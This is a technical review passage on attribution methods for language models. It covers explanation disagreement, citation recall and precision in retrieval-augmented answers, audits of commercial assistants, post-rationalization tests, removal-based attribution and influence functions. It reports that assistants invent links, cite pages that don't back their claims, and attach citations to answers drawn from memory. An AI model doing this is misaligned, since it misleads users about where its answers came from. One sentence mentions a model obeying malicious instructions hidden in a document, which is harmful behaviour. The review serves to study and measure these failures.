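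*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares six methods on an older and a newer BERT-based classifier, and partly attributes their disagreement to biases toward particular words and positions. Its tests include artificial sequences of periods and commas, where no mark has a meaning that could justify a higher score.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are faithful either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to adjust how much the methods disagree when training a model. If methods agree because someone trained the model to make them agree, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

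### Finding the cause of a change

Two conflicting highlights can have quite different causes, and the remedy depends on which it is.

| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The method is unstable | SmoothGrad with too few noisy copies | Explain the same input again with new random numbers or more computation |
| The model is locally unstable, and the scores correctly show it | The gradient of the ripple changes from 11 to −9 | Make small changes around both inputs and see how the output responds |
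| The methods answer different questions | One measures slope, the other contribution | Compare their targets, references and definitions |

The ripple can cause the first problem as well as the second. With a noise level of 0.003, the slopes at the noisy copies have a standard deviation of about 7. The average slope over 50 copies is therefore typically off by about 1, which is as large as the score itself. Reducing this error to 0.1 takes 5,000 copies.

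*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) found a less obvious case in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, the choice of subnetworks can switch abruptly, making the output jump. The derivatives on either side don't include that jump, so the scores didn't add up to the right total, and the error was large and unstable. Keeping the choice fixed reduced the error substantially, but the scores then describe a model that can't switch subnetworks.

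When two methods give different scores, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output number and divide the input into the same parts. They argue that the disagreement is informative only if the methods also share a reference, a path and a way of changing the input. Otherwise, there is no reason to expect the scores to match.

### What smoothing and certificates guarantee

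Smoothing a network's kinks limits how quickly its gradient can change, but the scores then describe the smoothed network, while the original still makes the decisions. If the original has a real threshold, such as a temperature above which it recommends a hospital visit, smoothing spreads the threshold's effect over nearby temperatures where the original's advice doesn't change.

Certificates give a different kind of guarantee. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, hide everything except the highlighted parts of an input, then test whether the prediction stays the same when they reveal a few of the hidden parts. In one photograph, the parts that LIME highlighted were enough for a model to recognize a sea turtle, but with three more parts visible, the model predicted a coral reef.

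An explanation is "hard stable" up to $r$ parts if no addition of up to $r$ parts changes the prediction. Jin and colleagues propose measuring instead the share of such additions that leave it unchanged. An auditor can estimate this by trying random additions. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true share with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the number of trials must be at least

$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

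For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this is 738 runs of the model, whatever its size.

This certificate covers the prediction, not the scores. It doesn't guarantee that a reworded question would get the same highlights, or that the output depended on the highlighted parts. A model that always gives the same answer would get a perfect certificate for any highlight, even a random one. The definition also compares other predictions only with the prediction made from the highlighted parts alone. An explanation can therefore be stable even if those parts lead to "negative" and the full review leads to "positive", so an auditor also has to check that these two predictions agree.

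In tests on image models, LIME and SHAP gave more stable explanations than gradient methods, and all of them did better than random highlights. On RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart.

An older certificate can guarantee that no small addition changes the prediction, but only for a smoothed model, which averages its outputs over many randomly masked copies of the input. If each part stays visible with probability $\lambda$, the guarantee covers at most $1/(2\lambda)$ added parts. Covering just two parts means hiding an average of three quarters of the input in each copy, and Jin and colleagues found that this much masking lowers accuracy. A bank that wanted the guarantee to hold for its actual decisions would have to make them with the less accurate model.

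## How do answer systems attach citations, and do the sources support the statements?

Highlights attribute an answer to words in the question, whereas citations attribute it to pages that the system fetched. In many systems, a citation such as the link to the hospital leaflet under the warfarin answer starts as a page number that the language model predicts in the same way as the surrounding words. Software then turns the number into a link, although it looks like a footnote that someone added after reading the leaflet.

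### From the question to the link

*CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how a document's presentation affects whether a model cites it, uses instructions modelled on commercial search assistants. The model writes up to three search queries per turn, and a search tool returns pages, each with an identifier. Software extracts the text of these pages and places it in the model's input next to the question. Under the instructions, the model must answer only from this text, attach an identifier to each factual claim, and state what is missing if the pages are insufficient.

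*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways to give a model the retrieved text, such as feeding it into the model's internal activity or using it to adjust the scores of possible next tokens. Placing labelled pages in the input has the advantage of letting the model refer to them by number.

Deep-research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, add another step. In the systems that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, several "researcher" models each write a one-page note. Another model then writes the report from these notes, a plan and a numbered list of web addresses. If a researcher model wrongly writes that the leaflet forbids all painkillers, the writing model can repeat the note accurately and cite the leaflet, but the report will still be wrong about what the leaflet contains.

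### Three ways to attach a citation

In the simplest method, the model writes citations as it answers. The retrieved pages are in its input, but nothing ensures that it cites the right one. Software can reject any identifier that the search tool didn't return. This rules out invented addresses, but the model can still cite page 3 for a claim that appears only on page 2.

A system can also write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, compared this with citing sources while writing, using factual questions and the ChatGPT model of March 2023. When the model saw five passages and cited them as it wrote, the citations fully supported 73.6% of its sentences. When it answered from memory and a search tool then picked the best match for each sentence, the figure was 26.7%. The answers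 from memory were almost as good, with 38.3% of the expected facts compared with 40.4% for the answers written from passages. A statement with a bad citation may therefore still be true. Gao and colleagues found that answers from memory were often correct but hard to match because they didn't resemble any retrieved passage.

Much of that gap probably arose because the model wrote without seeing any sources. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), researchers removed the citations that Llama 3.1 70B had included in its answers and had a smaller model add new ones. The share of supported sentences fell only from 61.4% to 54.8%, and the share of useful citations rose from 58.1% to 65.9%. Results for a second model, Mixtral, were similar. The smaller model seems to have cited more selectively. However, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat,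 Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that a citation added afterwards can't be a record of what the first model relied on.

In the last method, the model returns a location in a stored document, and software copies the quotation from there. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such tool for developers, Anthropic's Citations API, which returns references with character positions in the source. A quotation copied by software can't contain invented words, but it can still mislead. If the leaflet reads "do not take ibuprofen unless your doctor has told you to", a system could quote only "do not take ibuprofen".

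### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao and colleagues built a benchmark called ALCE, which measures citations with two numbers. Let $C$ be the set of passages that a sentence $s$ cites, and let $\phi(C, s)$ be 1 if these passages together support the whole sentence, and 0 otherwise. The first number, citation recall, is the share of sentences for which $\phi(C, s) = 1$. A sentence with no citation counts as 0.

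Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it anyway:

$$\phi(\{c\}, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1.$$

A citation counts as precise if it isn't irrelevant and the sentence it belongs to has a recall of 1.

Suppose the medical assistant fetches five pages and then writes four sentences. Page 1 warns people on warfarin against taking a group of painkillers called NSAIDs. Page 2 is the ibuprofen leaflet. Page 3 explains that naproxen is an NSAID, page 4 is a forum post that calls paracetamol "usually safer", and page 5 describes knee exercises.

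| Sentence | Pages cited | Supported | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoid ibuprofen while you take warfarin, because together they raise the risk of bleeding." | 2 and 5 | yes | 1 of 2 |
| "Avoid naproxen too." | 1 and 3 | yes | 2 of 2 |
| "Paracetamol is usually safer and works just as well on knees." | 4 | no | 0 of 1 |
| "Ask a pharmacist before you take any new painkiller." | none | no | none |

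Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations are precise, so precision is 60%. The citation to the knee exercises is irrelevant to the first sentence because the leaflet alone supports it. The naproxen sentence needs both of its pages, so both citations are precise. The forum post supports half of the paracetamol sentence but gets no credit. The advice to ask a pharmacist lowers recall, although few readers would want a source for it.

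Other studies check each cited page against its sentence separately. Neither page alone supports the naproxen sentence, and only the leaflet passes, so the same answer scores 1 out of 5, or 20%. The score differs only because the definition does, which is a good reason to check the definitions before comparing percentages from different studies.

Both ALCE measures also treat all sentences and citations as equally important. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long a character was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months", the only thing the user asked about. A system can also get nearly perfect scores by copying the first search result and citing it. Gao and colleagues therefore also measure whether an answer is fluent and correct.

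### Who decides whether a page supports a sentence?

People can match claims to citations, but they need rules. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* instructs annotators to look for citations in the sentence itself, nearby sentences and the reference list, and to search for paraphrases of the sentence's key terms. Annotators may also need context to understand the claim. In an answer about penguins, the word "tallest" might have its own citation, and the annotator has to work out that the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

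Human judgement is too expensive for large studies, so researchers automate it with entailment models, which are trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Gao and colleagues used one with 11 billion parameters, and its results matched human judgements in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision. The model can't detect partial support. If a sentence cites the leaflet and also a page that supports half of the claim, the model counts the second page as irrelevant, though a person might find it useful.

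Newer studies use a general language model for these judgments instead. For *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected about 80,000 of the model's verdicts and had people check 100. The correlation between the model's verdicts and people's was 0.62. If both had accepted half of the pairs, they would have agreed 81% of the time, about as often as the entailment model agreed with people in 2023.

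An error rate of that size matters most when a system is good. Let $p$ be the true share of supported citations, $a$ the chance that the judge accepts a supported one, and $b$ the chance that it rejects an unsupported one. The measured share is

$$m = a\,p + (1 - b)(1 - p).$$

With $a = b = 0.81$, a system whose citations are 90% supported gets a measured score of only 75%. Conversely, a measured score of 79% would correspond to a true rate of 97%, and a measured 58% to a true 63%. The judge's real error rates are unlikely to be equal in both directions, so these figures can't be used to correct published results. But they show that scores from a judge like this can't establish whether a good system makes errors in 3% or 20% of its citations.

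Selecting answers with an automatic judge also inflates that judge's scores. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. The automatic score rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but human ratings rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%.

### What audits have found

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used browser scripts to put 303 questions to nine public search and deep-research products. Their results are as of 27 August 2025. Over half the questions were about debated issues, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and the rest came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The table shows the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported, and the share of citations where the cited page supported the statement.

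| Product | Unsupported statements (%) | Accurate citations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5 | 58.0 |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9 | 31.4 |

The other three products, all ordinary search assistants, had accuracies of 40% to 68%. GPT-5 did far better in deep research than in web search, so a model's result in one product can't be assumed to hold in another.

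Some of these figures may be unreliable. The default judge was GPT-5, and language models sometimes favour their own output, which may have helped the top-ranked product. The paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3% instead of 50.3%. Perplexity's results are also hard to reconcile. Its average report had about six citations, of which 58% were accurate, yet the share of unsupported statements implies that only about one report in six contained a relevant statement with any support. Both results are possible only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

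Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC tested 14 newer models in May 2026. They built their own research agent and changed only the model inside it, so the results don't describe the AI companies' own products. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 76.8%, while its successor Opus 4.6 reached 54.2%.

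Parts of their method lower these scores. If a paragraph's only citation is at the end, they apply it to every earlier sentence, including general remarks that the cited page was unlikely to contain. They also judge each page separately, so a sentence that combines two sources can fail against both. The number of questions is also uncertain. They report 130, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are possible with 30 questions and not with 130.

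Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times the agent could search or use other tools. With a limit of 2 calls, the cited pages supported about 79% of claims for GPT-5.4 and 80% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a limit of 150, they supported 17% and 58%. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload. An agent with more sources may also write more sentences that combine them, and these fail when each page is checked separately. Checking the cited pages together, as ALCE does, would help distinguish these explanations.

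Earlier results for commercial products were higher. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes another benchmark's citation accuracy figures of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. These figures from 2025 and 2026 range from 17% to 94% depending on the system, its settings, the questions and the definition used, so a general claim that "AI citations are 60% accurate" has little meaning.

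The largest study with human judges is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers about news from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, collected in late May and early June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

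The 31% is the share of answers with significant problems, including answers with no sources, so it doesn't measure how many citations are bad. 42% of Gemini's answers had no direct link, and if the journalists rated all of those as significant problems, those Gemini answers make up about a third of the 31%. An answer with several citations can also fail because any one of them is wrong. If an answer has ten citations, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%.

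Every question included a request to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. This may have led Gemini to write phrases such as "according to NPR sources" without linking to any NPR page. The journalists also worked for the organisations the assistants were citing, which want more control over how AI companies use their content. Still, many of the errors the journalists describe are easy to verify.

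The products may have improved since. The BBC had run a smaller study earlier, and the share of answers to the BBC's own questions with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. There doesn't seem to be a third round yet. In July 2026 the EBU was still campaigning with the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

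### What a reader finds behind the link

Some citations link to pages that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that 3% to 13% of cited URLs were invented across commercial models and deep-research agents. In the EBU study, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced realistic links to pages that had never existed, some on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted articles on controversial topics.

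A link may fail because the page has moved or the site blocks automated visitors, so a dead link doesn't prove that the system made it up. Software can largely avoid showing dead links by checking each address first. In the agent that Onweller and colleagues built, only 1 of 2,159 link checks failed for GPT-5.4.

Dead links also affect the other statistics. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15% of web addresses that their software couldn't open. If 10% of a system's citations are dead links and 80% of the rest are accurate, only 72% of all its citations are useful to a reader.

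More often, the cited page exists but doesn't contain the claim. When the German broadcaster ARD asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, Perplexity answered that ARD's news programme describes his rule as "authoritarian and illiberal", but the page it cited doesn't contain that description. Gemini attributed remarks to Radio France but linked to a video from a British newspaper. Perplexity found nothing about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute on a Georgian channel's website and answered that, "according to" the channel, he hadn't made one.

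A cited page that doesn't support the claim is usually still about the right subject, so a quick look won't reveal the problem. In the PwC tests, 93.7% of GPT-5.4's citations led to a relevant page, but only 47.7% of the pages backed the claim. Nearly half of its citations therefore led to a page that was relevant but didn't back the claim.

Partial support takes even longer to notice. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed answer about China's exports, but the two sources it cited lacked many of the numbers. A reader who found the first few numbers might reasonably stop checking. A yes-or-no measure counts such a citation as a complete failure, the same as a link to an unrelated page, although the reader may still learn something true from the source. That strictness is sensible for medical advice, because the unsupported part could be the dose.

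Finally, a cited page can support the statement and still be wrong. When asked about Musk's salute, Gemini relied on a Radio France comedy segment without mentioning that it was satire. Two assistants cited a Czech site that the country's military intelligence service had identified as a source of Russian disinformation. In May 2026 the start-up Forum AI reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok had cited state-controlled media in 35% of their answers about foreign policy, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. However, Forum AI used its own AI model as the judge, and a state outlet can be the right source for a government's official position. Recall and precision can't detect errors in the source itself. If the forum post about paracetamol were wrong, an assistant that repeated it word for word and cited it would still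 score perfectly on both.

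## Did the answer actually depend on the cited source?

A cited page can fully support a statement without having contributed to it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?", answers "Berlin", and cites document 1, which begins "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model may have taken the answer from that document. But it could also have generated the answer from its training and then searched for a document to cite that matched, and the reader would see the same answer and citation.

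Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization: the model produces a statement from something other than the cited source, then attaches a citation that fits. Sometimes this leads to a visible mistake. In their example, document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife, and a model that only looked for the word "Berlin" might cite it too. Anyone who opened document 2 would notice the error, but reading the documents wouldn't reveal that the model hadn't used document 1.

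They define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, and the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Suppose the medical assistant misreads the hospital leaflet and writes that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. A link to the leaflet would show where the mistake came from, but it wouldn't be a faithful citation under this definition because the leaflet doesn't support the statement.

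Wallat and colleagues make the causal condition testable by deriving two consequences from it. First, if someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it another way, such as from memory. Second, adding irrelevant documents shouldn't change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. An outsider can't fully check the first consequence, since a model that switches to memory gives the same answer as before. Wallat and colleagues test the second in their experiment.

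### Planting words in another document

The researchers used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took a phrase the model had attached a citation to, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it at the end of a different document, and asked the question again. A bare phrase gives the model no information, so they counted a citation of the altered document as post-rationalization. This happened in 57% of cases when the model had judged the altered document relevant but not cited it, 55% when it had cited the document for something else, and 12% when the document was random.

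These are raw rates. They don't show how often the model would have cited the same document without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with this comparison, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their main test works as follows:

1. The model receives a question and five passages. It answers in sentences that each end with exactly one citation.
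2. Software picks the four consecutive words of a sentence that contain the most characters and appends them to a passage that the answer didn't cite. The passage that the sentence did cite stays in the input.
3. The model answers again. Software finds the new sentence that best matches the original one and checks whether it cites the altered passage.
4. The researchers subtract the rate at which the model cites that passage for the same sentence without the planted words:

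$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{not planted}).$$

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

The second term of the formula is zero in this version of the test. The model always picks the most probable token, so without the planted words it would receive its original input and repeat its original answer, which didn't cite the passage.

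The subtraction matters much more in another version, where the altered passage is one that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Because the researchers chose passages this way, 100% of the original answers cited them. The model cited them somewhere in 79% to 90% of its new answers, which would look like very frequent post-rationalization without that baseline. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the planted words had an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points.

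The table gives the results of the main test, in percent. The last three columns are for search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

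Across the three Wikipedia datasets, the planted words moved 145 of the Qwen model's 1,123 citations, or about one in eight. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, which has different sources and longer answers, so a rate from one dataset can't describe a model in general.

Wallat and colleagues' 57% is about four times Khan and Bhuyan's 14.0% on NQ, although both studies drew their questions from the same collection. One reason is that Wallat and colleagues counted only new answers that repeated the planted phrase. In Khan and Bhuyan's control runs, 60% to 74% of answers repeated the four words with nothing planted. Even if all the moved citations were in those answers, counting only those answers would raise the 14% to at most about 23% (14% divided by 0.6). The models also differ, and the citation formats may too. The answers that Wallat and colleagues print attach up to three citations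 to a single phrase, so a model could add the altered document without dropping the original, whereas the Qwen model had to choose between them.

### Does training for correct answers help?

The three search agents were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Here the reward depended mainly on whether the final answer matched a reference answer. An agent that gets better at finding answers might also rely more on what it reads, which might make its citations harder to change.

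Khan and Bhuyan found no such improvement. Only one of the 12 comparisons with the original model was statistically significant, and in that one the agent did worse, with R-Search's rate on RAGTruth 3.0 points higher. This isn't very surprising, because none of the rewards took citations into account.

However, the study could only rule out large improvements. Khan and Bhuyan calculate that it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, which on NQ would mean halving the rate. The confidence interval for Search-R1 on NQ runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so the data are compatible with a reduction of almost half. On RAGTruth, the original rate was 2.9%, so a 7-point improvement was impossible.

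The test conditions were also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to run their own searches over several turns but here received five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the two models' results cover different sets of answered questions.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the test to the training reward, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. If the words always came at the end of a passage, as they did here, a model could avoid the penalty by ignoring the ends of passages.

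### What a moved citation shows

A citation that moves to the altered passage may still be faithful. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage contains the words of the claim, and that the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. The cartoon summary already mentioned Batman and the Joker. With "Heath Ledger plays the" added at the end, it comes close to stating the answer, so citing it could be a clumsy attempt to follow the instructions. They haven't checked by hand how often this explanation applies. They also didn't try appending four unrelated words, so part of the effect could come from the position of the added text.

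The test also changes the input, while the reader wants to know about the original answer. In the first run, the model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article about him and cited the article for that reason, even though the planted words misled it later. A citation that doesn't change under the test may still be post-rationalized. A model that answered "Berlin" from memory and then chose document 1 because its meaning fit the answer would pass every time.

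The 14% is therefore the share of citations that four copied words can move, not an upper or lower limit on the share that are unfaithful. It is still a good reason for doubt, because a citation that follows surface wording in an altered input may have done so in the original.

Abbas and colleagues tested the first consequence instead, by altering facts in the retrieved passages. In one case they changed the year to 1952 in passages about the film *Smokey and the Bandit*. The model still wrote 1977, the correct year, and cited three of the passages. In the four larger models they tested, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so a citation doesn't show that the model used its sources.

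The models kept the original value more often when the new one was less plausible. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved a date by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate of how often the model ignores its sources. An early version of the experiment, which left the passages' titles unchanged, gave a rate of 18.7% with the default change of 18 to 40 years. The rate fell to 8.2% after the researchers corrected the titles and excluded questions that contained the value.

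This test, too, provides little evidence about the source of the original answer when the model's memory and the passages agree. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values without any passages, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. This shows that it usually follows the passages when they conflict with its memory. The original passages agreed with its memory, so either could have produced the answer.

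Abbas and colleagues also report that automatic support checks did no better than chance at finding the claims that came from memory. They attribute this to models choosing passages that agree with what they have written. That explanation would hold for ordinary documents, but in this experiment the cited passages contradicted the claims, so a good check should have caught them. The entailment models used for the checks seem to have overlooked changed numbers.

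### Removing passages

Another approach is to take passages away and measure how much less probable the answer becomes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this with single sentences. Their software removes a random selection of sentences from the retrieved text and computes the probability that the model gives to its original answer, without generating a new one. It repeats this 32 to 256 times and fits a linear formula to the results:

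$$\ln\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if absent, $f(v)$ is the probability of the answer, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, unlike a probability.

Normally, 32 runs would be far too few to determine 98 weights, one for each sentence. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a fitting method that penalizes large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. If the model answered entirely from memory, all the weights should be close to zero.

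In tests on two small models, ContextCite with 32 runs predicted the effect of removing sentences at least as well as leave-one-out, attention weights and gradients. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in a document and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source in more than 95% of cases. It can also find a sentence that the model misread, which a support check would miss because the sentence doesn't support the answer.

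Removing a sentence can leave an unnatural text, as removing words does, though the damage is usually smaller. Overdetermination is a more serious problem. Suppose the leaflet and the forum post both warn against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, and the assistant's answer has these probabilities:

| Pages in the input | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 |
| Leaflet only | 0.9 |
| Forum post only | 0.9 |
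| Neither | 0.3 |

Removing either page alone changes the probability by 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, although together they raise it from 0.3 to 0.9.

The Shapley value avoids this by averaging each page's contribution over every possible order of adding the pages. The leaflet raises the probability by 0.6 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes after the forum post, so its average is 0.3. The forum post also gets 0.3. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies this averaging to retrieved documents for each token of the output. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses it to divide revenue among the sources of a summary, partly because the shares add up to the whole, as they add up to 0.6 here. An exact calculation needs every subset of the pages, which is 32 for five pages and more than a million for twenty.

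ContextCite also gives both pages credit. The log-odds are 2.20 for a probability of 0.9 and −0.85 for 0.3. If all four combinations count equally and there is no LASSO penalty, the best linear fit gives each page a weight of 1.52. But a linear formula can't represent that either page alone is enough. It predicts a probability of 0.95 with both pages, 0.81 with one and 0.48 with neither, when the true values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3.

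The leaflet gets a Shapley value of 0.3 even if the model took the warning from the forum post. That value would fall to 0.2 if a third page repeated the warning, however reliable the leaflet is.

### Training a model with removal tests

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use removal to teach a model to cite better. If $r$ is a statement, $C$ is the full retrieved text and $E$ is the cited part, the reward is

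$$\ln p(r \mid E) - \ln p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

A citation gets a high reward if the cited text alone makes the statement probable and the rest of the text doesn't. The model proposes up to ten citations for each statement, and software keeps the one with the highest reward. Further training teaches the model to prefer these citations from the start.

In the example with two pages, citing only the leaflet gives $\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.9 = 0$, although the leaflet fully supports the warning. Citing both pages gives $\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.3 = 1.10$, so the reward is higher for listing every page that contains the fact. Adding a page about knee exercises still gives 1.10, because an irrelevant page changes neither probability. Without some other restriction, a model could therefore learn to cite too much. Chuang and colleagues limit the length of citations and add random citations to some of the training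 examples so that longer ones aren't always preferred. Without the added random citations, citation precision on one dataset was 62.9% instead of 82.3%.

The full method raised the average F1 score, which combines citation recall and precision, from 73.8 to 79.1 on five datasets. These scores don't measure faithfulness, because GPT-4o judged only whether the cited sentences supported the statements. Faithfulness may have improved too, since the reward is based on what the model depends on.

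Results on the same benchmark suggest that the sentences an answer depends on are often the ones that support it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average F1 score of 19.7 when it wrote its own citations and 68.9 when ContextCite chose the sentences for it using 256 runs. Some of that gap may be because a small model has trouble with the citation format.

Removal did much worse in Abbas and colleagues' experiment. They measured how often a method ranks a random claim from the passages as more dependent on them than a random claim from memory. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Leave-one-out was right 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, and ContextCite was right 51% of the time on the one model they tested it on. That model had only 35 claims from memory, so ContextCite's confidence interval is wide, from 41% to 61%.

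They suspect that redundant evidence is the cause, as in the example with two pages. But removing all the passages at once, which leaves no redundancy between them, still gave only 62% to 75%. The remaining overlap is between the passages and the model's memory. Without any passages, the models still produced the value for 10% to 60% of the claims that had followed the altered passages. For such a claim, removal shows little dependence on the passages even if the model used them.

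### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that produce a citation. They gave the model the same question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. The instructions were to add "[1]" only if the answer came from the document. They then copied the activity of one part of the model from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence with a full stop.

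No single part of the model controlled the decision to cite. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the model's preference for citing, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%. An early layer seems to mark "Uganda" in the document, and this mark affects how the model processes "Uganda" in the question. Copying the activity at that second "Uganda" from one run to the other was enough to restore or suppress the citation, although the text of the question was identical in both runs. The activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

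Van Dort and Heuss also adjusted the parts of the model they had found. Strengthening some of them by 20% restored more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out, and weakening others removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. The answers stayed largely the same. The researchers conclude that whether the model cites a source may depend on a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer and relies on simple cues such as matching names. This would help explain why a few copied words can move a citation.

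However, the study didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so it can't show that answering and citing are separate processes. It covers one model and mostly inputs with one document, where the model only has to decide whether to cite, not which document to cite. On questions with several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones from 0.1% to only 2.4%, so these parts explain little of how the model chooses between documents.

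The irrelevant documents may also have made name matching look more important than it is. They were about other subjects, so a matching name was enough to tell the relevant documents from the irrelevant ones. A document such as "Uganda exports coffee" would be a better test, because it names the country without giving its capital. If the model still cited it for "Kampala", that would be much stronger evidence that it matches names and doesn't check where its answer came from.

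## How is the influence of training examples on one output estimated?

The direct way to test whether one of the medical assistant's "influential examples" affected its answer is to retrain the model without it. The resulting change in the output is the leave-one-out effect. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model's parameters after training on all the data, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ the parameters after training without example $z$. The effect on a query $q$ is

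$$L(q, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(q, \hat\theta),$$

where $L$ is the loss and the query is the question about ibuprofen together with the assistant's answer. If the effect is positive, the answer is less probable without the text, so the text supported it.

Testing every example this way takes one training run per example, and a language model may learn from hundreds of millions of texts. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to use a technique from statistics to estimate each example's effect without retraining.

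### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples, $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. At the minimum, the gradient of $R$ is zero. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimizes $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$ instead. The minimum moves by some amount $\Delta$, and the gradient must be zero at the new place too:

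$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0.$$

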